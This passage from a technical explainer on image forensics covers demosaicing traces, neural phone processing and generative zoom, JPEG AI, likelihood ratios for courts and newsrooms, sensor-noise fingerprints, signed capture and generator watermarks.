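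At full resolution, software can rearrange the measurements into a Bayer layout, which is called remosaicing, and then demosaic the result. The picture should again contain a pattern that repeats every two pixels, perhaps mixed with one that repeats with the original groups. But remosaicing reduces image quality. In tests by Tedla and colleagues, swapping pixels on difficult Quad-Bayer patches produced about 15 times the squared error of a network trained on such mosaics. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to use networks that convert the grouped mosaic directly to a color picture.

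### Merged frames and neural demosaicing

A handheld phone moves slightly between the frames of a burst. After software aligns the frames, a point that fell on a red filter in one frame may fall on a green filter in the next. If the shifts are random, the chance that a given point never falls on a green filter in eight frames is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%. For red it is (3/4)⁸, or about 10%. The software can then use real green measurements for nearly every pixel of the merged picture, and the difference between acquired and interpolated pixels largely disappears.

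A phone may also merge the raw frames into a single, cleaner mosaic before demosaicing, which leaves a regular pattern but reduces the noise that carries it. If the phone is on a tripod, the frames may not shift at all, in which case merging them doesn't fill in the missing colors. Two photographs from the same phone can therefore differ in their trace because the phone moved more during one of them.

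A network can also remove noise, demosaic and enlarge the picture in one step, as the one in *Deep Burst Super-Resolution* (2021) does with a burst of raw frames. Baek and colleagues at Samsung designed a version for hexadeca-Bayer sensors that is small enough to run on a phone. Its first layer condenses each 4×4 block of one color into a single grid position. The network then estimates how objects moved between the frames, aligns and merges the frames' features, and enlarges the result to the size of the finished picture.

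For that enlargement, the network calculates several values at each grid position and arranges them as a small block of pixels. Each place in the block has its own learned weights, so the values could vary slightly in a pattern that repeats from block to block. A generator's decoder can leave a false pattern for the same reason. A genuine photograph might then lack a camera's usual trace and contain something closer to a generator's. Baek and colleagues evaluated image quality and speed, so it isn't known how strong such a pattern would be.

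Neural demosaicing of a single frame should leave more of the original structure, since the mosaic's layout stays fixed. In the most successful design of Tedla and colleagues, the network also receives a map of the filter colors along with the mosaic. But the target pictures used in training come from pixel-shift exposures, shrunk fourfold to reduce noise, and contain no alternation between acquired and interpolated pixels. Any alternation in the output therefore counts as an error during training, so a better network should leave a weaker trace. Tedla and colleagues didn't measure the remaining pattern either.

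Portrait mode can remove the trace from the background, because blurring mixes acquired and interpolated pixels there. The background may then look replaced on a forensic map. Apple's software also adds an artificial noise pattern to the blurred area. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* proposes using that pattern to identify affected regions, and *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) suggests the same for diagonal patterns in Samsung's portrait photographs. If an analyst finds one of these patterns, portrait mode can explain the missing trace.

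Some traces of the sensor survive in photographs from current phones. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) looked for each sensor's unique pattern of pixel sensitivity in 1,200 photographs from 30 phones of recent models, including the iPhone 17 Pro Max and Galaxy S25 Ultra. The usual score often failed to tell phones of the same model apart, because their photographs share a component that inflates it. When they subtracted each photograph's average score for the other phones of that model, they could match photographs to phones substantially better. If these tiny differences between pixels survive in the finished picture, the demosaicing trace might too, but only direct measurements could confirm it.

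Few tests of detectors have used recent phones. In *Deepfakes*, Keuper and Keuper (2025) photographed the same scenes with an iPhone 13 mini in good light and in poor light, when the phone does more merging and enhancement. One frequency-based detector recognized all the photographs taken in good light as real, but only half of those taken in poor light. Another detector's accuracy rose from 89% in good light to 100% in poor light. The experiment used only a few dozen pictures, so it is weak evidence, and a larger one is needed.

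von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, provided more data. They collected 935,399 phone photographs from the web and ran twelve general-purpose detectors on about 9,000 of them. With thresholds fitted to recent generated images, the detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the photographs. More elaborate processing in the phone didn't explain the false alarms. Compared with old phones, those with a first generation of neural processing had a higher false alarm rate for two detectors, a lower one for four, and no clear difference for six.

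Web collections contain mostly photographs from old phones. Of the roughly 676,000 photographs that von Stryk and Keuper could assign to a release year, only 212 came from phones released in 2021 or later. The photographs had also been on the web, so resizing and compression may have hidden differences between the phones. How neural processing in current phones affects false alarms is still an open question.

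### Cameras that invent detail

A network that merges or demosaics is designed to reconstruct what the sensor recorded, but some camera modules also add plausible detail. Masud and colleagues, from Samsung and the University of Toronto, identify digital zoom and low-light enhancement as the riskiest of these modules.

With a fourfold zoom, a 12-megapixel picture comes from a sixteenth of the sensor. If that area has 750,000 pixels, the camera measures 750,000 values, but the picture needs 36 million, three for each pixel. About 2% of the picture's color values therefore correspond to a measurement, compared with a third in an ordinary photograph.

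Networks fill this gap with whatever detail made pictures look sharp in training. Masud and colleagues show a license plate on which R and M turned into A and N, and an 8 came to look like a B. In other examples, zoom software changed the direction of a person's gaze and the shape of the teeth, turned brown eyes green, removed the strap of a bag, and changed "mail" to "mall". Low-light enhancement made a QR code unreadable and turned an "i" into an "l". They add that most invented detail is harmless texture, but that a wrong license plate could become evidence against the car's owner.

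Their remedy is to store a way back to the earlier picture. While the photograph is being processed, the camera still has the image x that went into the generative module as well as the module's output y. A small neural network learns to predict the difference between them, so that subtracting its prediction from y gives an approximation of x:

x̂ = y − Θ(position, Φ(y))

Φ is a 127 KB encoder that summarizes the surroundings of each pixel. It is the same for all photographs of one type, such as zoomed pictures of text. Θ is a 53 KB decoder that the camera adjusts to each photograph in 1,000 training steps. Together they take up 180 KB, which fits into the metadata of a JPEG or HEIC file, so anyone with the file can compute x̂ without access to the phone.

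The table gives the typical error of the recovered picture in brightness levels out of 255, calculated from the published results. For comparison, a much larger network was tested on recovering the picture without any stored information.

| Type of picture | With 180 KB of metadata | Without metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Zoomed photographs | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Zoomed text | 7.0 | 11.1 |
| Low light | 3.9 | 18.0 |

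The metadata helps most in low light, because a brightened picture doesn't show how dark the original was. It adds little for zoomed photographs of everyday scenes. Masud and colleagues couldn't get the intermediate images from real phones, so they used public datasets and published networks instead. The adjustment took about 3 seconds on a data-center graphics processor, and they haven't tested it on a phone.

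The recovered picture can show that a letter was originally an R, but it probably can't restore the demosaicing trace, because an error of 4 to 7 levels is as large as the pixel-to-pixel differences that carry the trace in smooth areas. The metadata also needs protection against tampering, which Masud and colleagues leave to other work. It would be lost if a website stripped metadata from uploads.

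The trace is unlikely to survive generative zoom. The network replaces every pixel, and enlarging the picture to four times its width and height would stretch any remaining 2×2 pattern to 8×8. Whether the trace survives low-light enhancement, which keeps the picture's size, depends on how closely the network copies fine detail from its input.

### JPEG AI

Saving a photograph can also pass it through a neural decoder. JPEG AI, an international standard since February 2025, compresses pictures with a neural encoder and decoder much like Stable Diffusion's, but is designed to reproduce the original as faithfully as the file size allows. The decoder computes every pixel, so a photograph saved this way no longer contains any measured values.

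Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, compressed genuine photographs from several collections in this format and gave them to nine detectors of generated images. The average false alarm rates, calculated from their results, were:

| Bits per pixel | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Before compression | 11% |
| 0.12 | 72% |
| 0.25 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
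| 1.0 | 28% |

At 1 bit per pixel, or 1.5 MB for a 12-megapixel photograph, five of the nine detectors had false alarm rates of 8% or less, but one still flagged 97% of the photographs. Cannas and colleagues attribute the errors to the decoder's enlargement steps, which leave peaks in the spectrum like those of generated images, but weaker. Ordinary JPEG compression, by contrast, tended to make the detectors rate images as real.

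According to *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025), JPEG AI's preparation of the picture, which includes reducing the color resolution, also creates correlations between the color channels that are missing from uncompressed photographs. Ordinary JPEG files in which neighboring pixels share color values have similar correlations.

A photograph in this format may therefore have the strong color correlations that demosaicing produces, but no difference between acquired and interpolated positions. A detector that measures only color correlations could classify it as a file straight from a camera, while a test for the 2×2 pattern would classify it as non-native.

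JPEG AI leaves its own evidence in a file, which could show that such photographs are genuine. The format rounds the numbers in its latent, and *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* uses signs of this rounding to distinguish compressed photographs from generated images. This works better at low bitrates, where the other detectors make the most mistakes. The standard also specifies the decoder exactly, so files from different manufacturers should contain similar signs.

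### What counts as camera-made

"Made by a camera" can mean that the pixels came straight from the camera, that a sensor measured a third of the color values, or that the picture shows something that was in front of the lens. All three were usually true of photographs from older cameras. A photograph saved as JPEG AI meets only the third condition. The image of a license plate that a phone's zoom function has rewritten meets the first but not the third.

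von Stryk and Keuper call an image real if a camera captured it from a physical scene, regardless of the processing in the device, and fake only if a generative model synthesized its content. This works well for a photograph that a phone merged from eight frames. But the rewritten license plate fits both halves of the definition, since a camera captured the scene and a generative model supplied the letters.

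Keuper and Keuper would drop the technical definition and ask whether someone altered the picture with harmful intent. They acknowledge that pixels don't reveal intent, and they offer no rule for which enhancements should be acceptable. Asking about intent would also fail to flag the altered license plate, because nobody intended to change it.

The demosaicing trace reflects only how the pixel values were computed. If a phone redraws a distant face and leaves the rest of the photograph alone, the picture as a whole could pass the test even though the face is partly invented. A local test might mark the face as edited. The phone would have replaced those pixels, but the file would have come straight from the camera.

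## What a present or missing trace proves

A trace test measures how the pixel values in a file relate to one another, but a court or newsroom wants to know where the picture came from. Pictures with different histories can give the same result, so an analyst has to ask how much more often it occurs with one history than with another.

### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists answer this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under a rival one:

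LR = P(result | generated) / P(result | photograph)

At a 5% false alarm rate, for example, the one-class version of DCCT catches about 82% of generated images, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.82/0.05, or about 16. The ratio for an unflagged image is 0.18/0.95, or about 0.19, so photographs go unflagged about five times as often as generated images.

A ratio of 16 doesn't yet give the chance that a flagged image is generated. According to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025), the judge or jury should combine the expert's ratio with their own odds from before they saw the evidence:

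posterior odds = LR × prior odds

As an illustration, suppose that a website checks 10,000 images, of which 2% are generated, and that the detector performs as well there as on its benchmark:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 generated images | 163 | 37 |
| 9,800 photographs | 490 | 9,310 |

Only 163 of the 653 flagged images, or 25%, are generated. The formula gives the same answer, because multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 49 by 16.3 gives odds of about 1 to 3. If half of all the images were generated, 94% of the flagged images would be generated, because the same detector would have fewer photographs to flag by mistake.

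Reading a 5% false alarm rate as a 95% chance that a flagged image is generated is the prosecutor's fallacy. The 5% is the share of photographs that are flagged, while the 25% is the share of flagged images that are generated. The false alarm rate may also be much higher in practice. Sharing on Telegram raised MISLNet's from 3% to 45%. If DCCT's also rose to 45% and its detection rate stayed the same, fewer than 4% of the flagged images in this example would be generated.

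What to do about a flagged image also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A newsroom that considers rejecting a genuine photograph four times as harmful as publishing a generated one should reject a picture only if the odds are at least 4 to 1 that it is generated. The odds for this image, 1 to 3, are far too low. If publishing a generated picture would instead be ten times as harmful as rejecting a genuine one, the newsroom should hold back anything with odds above 1 to 10, including this image. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026), which deals with fake voices, describes the same approach in court, where the examiner reports the likelihood ratio and the court sets the threshold from its prior odds and the harm of each kind of mistake.

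A single ratio for all flagged images also discards information. Gallagher and Chen's peak score can be just above the threshold or in the hundreds, and the higher score is much better evidence of the trace. An examiner can instead convert each score into its own likelihood ratio. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) notes that researchers have published software that calculates likelihood ratios for fingerprints, footwear marks, glass fragments and many other kinds of evidence, but the software's output may need calibration. In a well-calibrated system, a reported ratio of 100 occurs 100 times as often under one explanation as under the other. Calibrating ratios for the demosaicing trace would require images with a history similar to that of the picture in question. A ratio calibrated on untouched camera files would be badly wrong for pictures from Facebook.

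### When the trace is present throughout

A demosaicing trace throughout an image is evidence that it came from a camera rather than a generator. The strength of this evidence depends on how often generated images show a similar pattern, which few studies have measured.

If an analyst tests n images from one generator and finds the trace in none of them, then with 95% confidence the share of that generator's images with the trace is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is about 3% for 100 images and 0.3% for 1,000. If 90% of untouched files from the relevant camera show the trace, finding it in an image gives a likelihood ratio in favor of the camera of at least 30 with 100 test images and 300 with 1,000. For a single test image the limit is 95%, so the one Stable Diffusion picture that Wong and Ng plotted provides almost no information about the rate. These figures apply only to the generator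 tested.

Even a very high likelihood ratio against the picture being fully generated leaves other explanations open. An editor may have pasted in a patch whose CFA phase happens to match, or changed an overexposed area where no trace was readable. The camera may have generated some of the detail. Someone can also imitate the trace, as Gallagher and Chen conceded in 2008, so tests on ordinary generated images can't provide a likelihood ratio for a case where someone had a reason to deceive the analyst.

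*Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition* ranks forensic findings on a scale from 0 to 4. A picture with no sign of alteration gets a 0, because an analyst can never show that an image is native, only that no evidence contradicts it.

### When the trace is absent throughout

The textbook chapter *Media Forensics* (Böhme and Kirchner, 2016) describes the absence of any demosaicing trace as an indication that a picture didn't come from a digital camera. Such a picture may still be a genuine picture of a real event. Many flatbed scanners measure all three colors without a filter mosaic, so an unaltered scan of a family photograph from the 1970s can lack the trace.

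Absence is also weak evidence because ordinary sharing so often erases the trace. Let s be the chance that a genuine photograph still has a readable trace when the analyst receives it. If generated images never have one, then

LR of absence = 1 / (1 − s)

For a file copied directly from a camera that normally leaves a clear trace, s might be 95%, which gives a ratio of 20. For a picture downloaded from a social network, s might be 5%. The ratio is then 1.05, so the missing trace is almost no evidence that the picture is generated. A better detector wouldn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect detection of the trace.

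An analyst can raise s by obtaining an earlier copy of the file. If the photographer still has the original and it shows a clear trace, the missing trace in the online copy needs no further explanation. If the supposed original lacks the trace too, the analyst can take pictures with the same camera model and settings and count how many lack the trace.

### When the trace breaks in one place

A local break raises a different question, whether someone edited part of a photograph. Let a be the chance that an edit produces a visible break when the surrounding trace is readable, and b the chance that an unedited photograph shows one anyway. The trace has to survive in the rest of the picture in both cases, so s cancels out:

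LR of a break = (s · a) / (s · b) = a / b

With made-up values of 70% for a and 2% for b, the comparison is:

| Chance that the trace has survived (s) | LR of absence everywhere | LR of a break |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 35 |
| 50% | 2 | 35 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 35 |

Breaks are rare in heavily shared pictures because these pictures seldom retain a trace. But where a break occurs, the intact part of the picture rules out most innocent explanations, because resizing, a screenshot or a sensor without color filters would have affected the whole picture. The cancellation isn't perfect, since compression can leave a trace so faint that the map becomes patchy, which raises b. If an analyst knows a file's entire history, the absence of a trace across the whole picture can be evidence as strong as a break, or stronger.

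The remaining innocent explanations, such as overexposure and portrait mode, mostly depend on where the trace breaks, so the analyst can check them. A region with a clear but shifted CFA phase is harder to explain this way, because overexposure and blur weaken the trace without shifting it.

Even then, the break shows only that something changed or replaced those pixels after demosaicing. On the scale in *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition*, camera traces can reach level 2 at most, which is locating an alteration. Identifying what someone did (level 3) or which tool they used (level 4) takes other evidence. Blurring a bystander's face by hand can leave a break much like the one left by inserting a weapon with an AI editor. Böhme and Kirchner note more generally that the same operation can be legitimate in one context and deceptive in another, so no detector can determine whether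 a picture is authentic in the ordinary sense.

The map can also show the reverse, a patch with the trace in a picture that otherwise lacks it. This could happen if someone pasted a photographed face into a generated scene or used AI to extend a photograph beyond its borders. The two areas evidently have different histories, but the patch that stands out is the photographed part.

### Real camera, unreal scene

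A picture can come straight from a camera and still mislead, so Ng, Chang and colleagues (2005) distinguish two levels of authenticity in *Physics-Motivated Features for Distinguishing Photographic Images and Computer Graphics*. Imaging-process authenticity means a real imaging device produced the picture. Scene authenticity means the picture shows a real scene that was in front of the device.

A photograph of a screen or a print is a real camera capture, but the scene it shows may not be real. The camera demosaics light from a street in the same way as light from a monitor displaying a generated street, so the new file can contain a perfect, unbroken demosaicing trace. The trace is about equally probable for a photograph of an event and a photograph of a picture of that event, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

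Evidence about the scene has to come from something other than demosaicing traces. Ng and colleagues distinguished photographs from computer renderings with 83.5% accuracy, using geometric features that reflect physical differences between the two, such as the sharp structures typical of computer graphics. They also proposed a countermeasure for recaptured images.

A photograph can be authentic in both senses and still have a false caption. For example, someone might post a genuine photograph of a 2019 flood as a picture of yesterday's flood.

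### What a court would need

Courts and newsrooms don't appear to have published guidance specific to demosaicing tests, so general rules on expert evidence apply. Under the Daubert standard, which US federal courts use, a judge considers whether a method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, what standards govern its use and how widely experts in the field accept it.

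*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) turns these factors into a scoring system for the hidden marks that some generators add to their images. Some conditions are mandatory, so high scores on other criteria can't always compensate for a serious failing. The central requirement is that an expert must be able to testify to a known and stable error rate for the specific piece of evidence, which a benchmark average doesn't provide.

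The demosaicing trace does well on several of the Daubert factors because its physical cause is clear and researchers have tested it for two decades. Its main weakness is the error rate. An expert could measure this rate for a full-size file from a known camera by testing many other files from the same model. For a picture that has passed through unknown apps, nobody can specify the right comparison group, so the expert may have to report that the test is uninformative. Under a guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, examiners may also express the strength of the evidence in words such as "moderate support", but these words are no more reliable than the likelihood ratio they are based on.

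False alarms do particular harm in court, where a person confronted with a genuine picture can claim that AI made it. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. A missing trace would make the claim sound scientific. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) notes that the claim can matter most when nobody can document who has handled a file.

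The same paper discusses Scotland's rule that crucial facts in a criminal case need evidence from a second, independent source. Two detectors don't necessarily meet that standard. If each has a likelihood ratio of 16, their combined ratio is 256 only if their errors are independent. Shrinking a photograph can remove its demosaicing trace and disturb its sensor noise at the same time, so both tests may flag it for the same innocent reason. The second result then adds little to the first, and much less than a witness who saw the photographer take the picture.

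### Fingerprints of a single sensor

Sensor noise contains each sensor's unique pattern of pixel sensitivity, which can provide more specific evidence than demosaicing. To estimate this pattern, an analyst takes N photographs from one camera, removes the noise from each with a filter F, and averages what the filter removed:

fingerprint = (1/N) · Σ [X_n − F(X_n)]

If a pixel is 1% too sensitive, it reads 101 where its neighbors read 100. Random noise of 3 levels hides this difference in a single photograph. Averaging 100 photographs from the same camera reduces the noise to 0.3 levels but leaves the difference of 1. The pattern of these differences across the sensor is the camera's fingerprint, and the analyst measures how well the noise in the disputed picture correlates with it.

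A fingerprint match links the picture to one particular camera, whereas the demosaicing trace at best suggests a type of camera. The analyst can also compare small blocks of the picture, and an edited region will show up as an area without a match. But the method requires the camera itself or enough other photographs from it. A picture that matches no available fingerprint may come from a different camera, so the method isn't a general test for generated images.

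In 2016, Böhme and Kirchner considered sensor noise and metadata the most reliable evidence for analyzing still images, partly because many realistic tests had confirmed that sensor noise could identify cameras. Identifying cameras is harder with newer phones, because photographs from phones of the same model share the component that Loison and colleagues had to subtract. Sensor noise also doesn't reveal what was photographed, since a photograph of a screen carries the camera's fingerprint too.

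### Cameras that sign their pictures

Tests that start from a finished picture are becoming less accurate as generators improve. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) ran twenty detectors on images from ten generators released over the past four years. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 76%. They propose certifying a picture as real only if no known generator can reproduce it closely, and they calibrate their test to certify at most 1% of generated images by mistake. At that limit, most of the other detectors, including the strongest (93% accurate), could certify almost no real pictures.

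But their own approach, which certifies a picture as genuine if a generator cannot reproduce it, is becoming less useful too. A 2022 generator failed to reproduce 1,116 of 3,000 images from Reddit, while generators from 2024 failed on only 55 to 79. The approach can therefore certify few genuine pictures now.

A camera can avoid the problem by signing each photograph at capture. It uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the image data, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes a single signed value, the check fails. The main industry standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), also lets compatible editing software add a signed record of each change. A valid record can therefore show that someone only cropped and brightened a photograph, which no demosaicing test could establish.

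Sony sells photographers a signing license for its Alpha and FX cameras for $24.99 a year, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*. In early December 2026, Sony added Camera Verify, which lets photographers share the results of the authenticity check as a web report (Pageau, 2026, *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*). The camera also records information that helps distinguish a three-dimensional subject from a flat picture on a screen, so the report covers part of what Ng and colleagues mean by scene authenticity. Sony states that Camera Verify doesn't check whether claims about what a photograph shows are true, and the service doesn't support video.

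Apple (2026) argues that when a phone adds C2PA metadata after capture, someone who has compromised the phone's software can alter the picture before the phone signs it. Apple's alternative, Reference Image, arrived in September 2026 on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. When the user switches it on, the sensor signs the raw values before the phone can process them, and two secure timestamps give the earliest and latest possible times of capture. The phone renews the first timestamp about every 15 minutes on average, depending on the network.

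These raw values are measurements that have not been demosaiced, so the signed file contains no demosaicing trace. If the user develops the picture, Apple's servers check the signature, demosaic the values and sign the finished image. The raw file moves to the phone's deleted photos and disappears after 30 days unless the user recovers it (Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). Once it is gone, an analyst can still verify the finished image but can no longer examine the original measurements.

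Apple also checks the raw data with statistical forensics. A private AI model scores whether the data looks physically plausible for one of the company's sensors, and Apple can revoke all the reference images from a sensor whose pictures deviate too far from that standard. Gregory notes that Apple's technical description doesn't specify whether this check looks for photographs of screens. Developers raised the same concern online, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor, Moving Provenance Trust* (2026). A valid signature on a photograph of a screen would correctly certify what the sensor measured but mislead viewers about the event.

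A missing signature is very weak evidence that an image is AI-generated, because most cameras don't sign photographs. A website can also strip the metadata that holds the signature, and a screenshot doesn't carry it over.

### Generators that mark their output

A generator's developer can hide a watermark in every picture the generator makes, as Google does with SynthID. A detected watermark is evidence that a particular system made or altered the picture, which a missing demosaicing trace cannot establish. But heavy processing can damage a watermark, and other developers may not add one, so a picture without a detectable watermark is not necessarily a photograph.

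| Method | What a positive result supports | What can remove the evidence | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing trace | A camera with color filters produced the pixels | Shrinking, compression, AI redrawing | Nobody |
| Sensor-noise fingerprint | One particular camera produced the pixels | AI redrawing, heavy processing | Someone with the camera or other photographs from it |
| Signed capture metadata | A certified camera recorded the data, and any signed edits followed | Metadata stripping, screenshots | Camera maker, photographer, editing software, websites |
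| Generator watermark | A particular generator made or altered the picture | Heavy processing | The generator's developer |

Of the four, only the demosaicing trace needs no cooperation, which makes it useful for old photographs and anonymous files, but it also provides the least specific evidence.

The EU's AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes since August 2, 2026, and it also requires providers of AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable format. Generators already on the market had until December 2 to comply with the marking requirement, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps for complying. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover,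 whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

If these marks work, they will change the base rate for every other test. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 images were generated. Suppose the website first removes 150 of them because they carry a mark. That leaves 50 generated images among 9,850, and the one-class detector would catch about 41 of them while still flagging 490 photographs. The share of flagged images that are generated would drop from 25% to about 8%. The remaining generated images might also be harder to detect than average, since they would include pictures from people who deliberately avoided marking.
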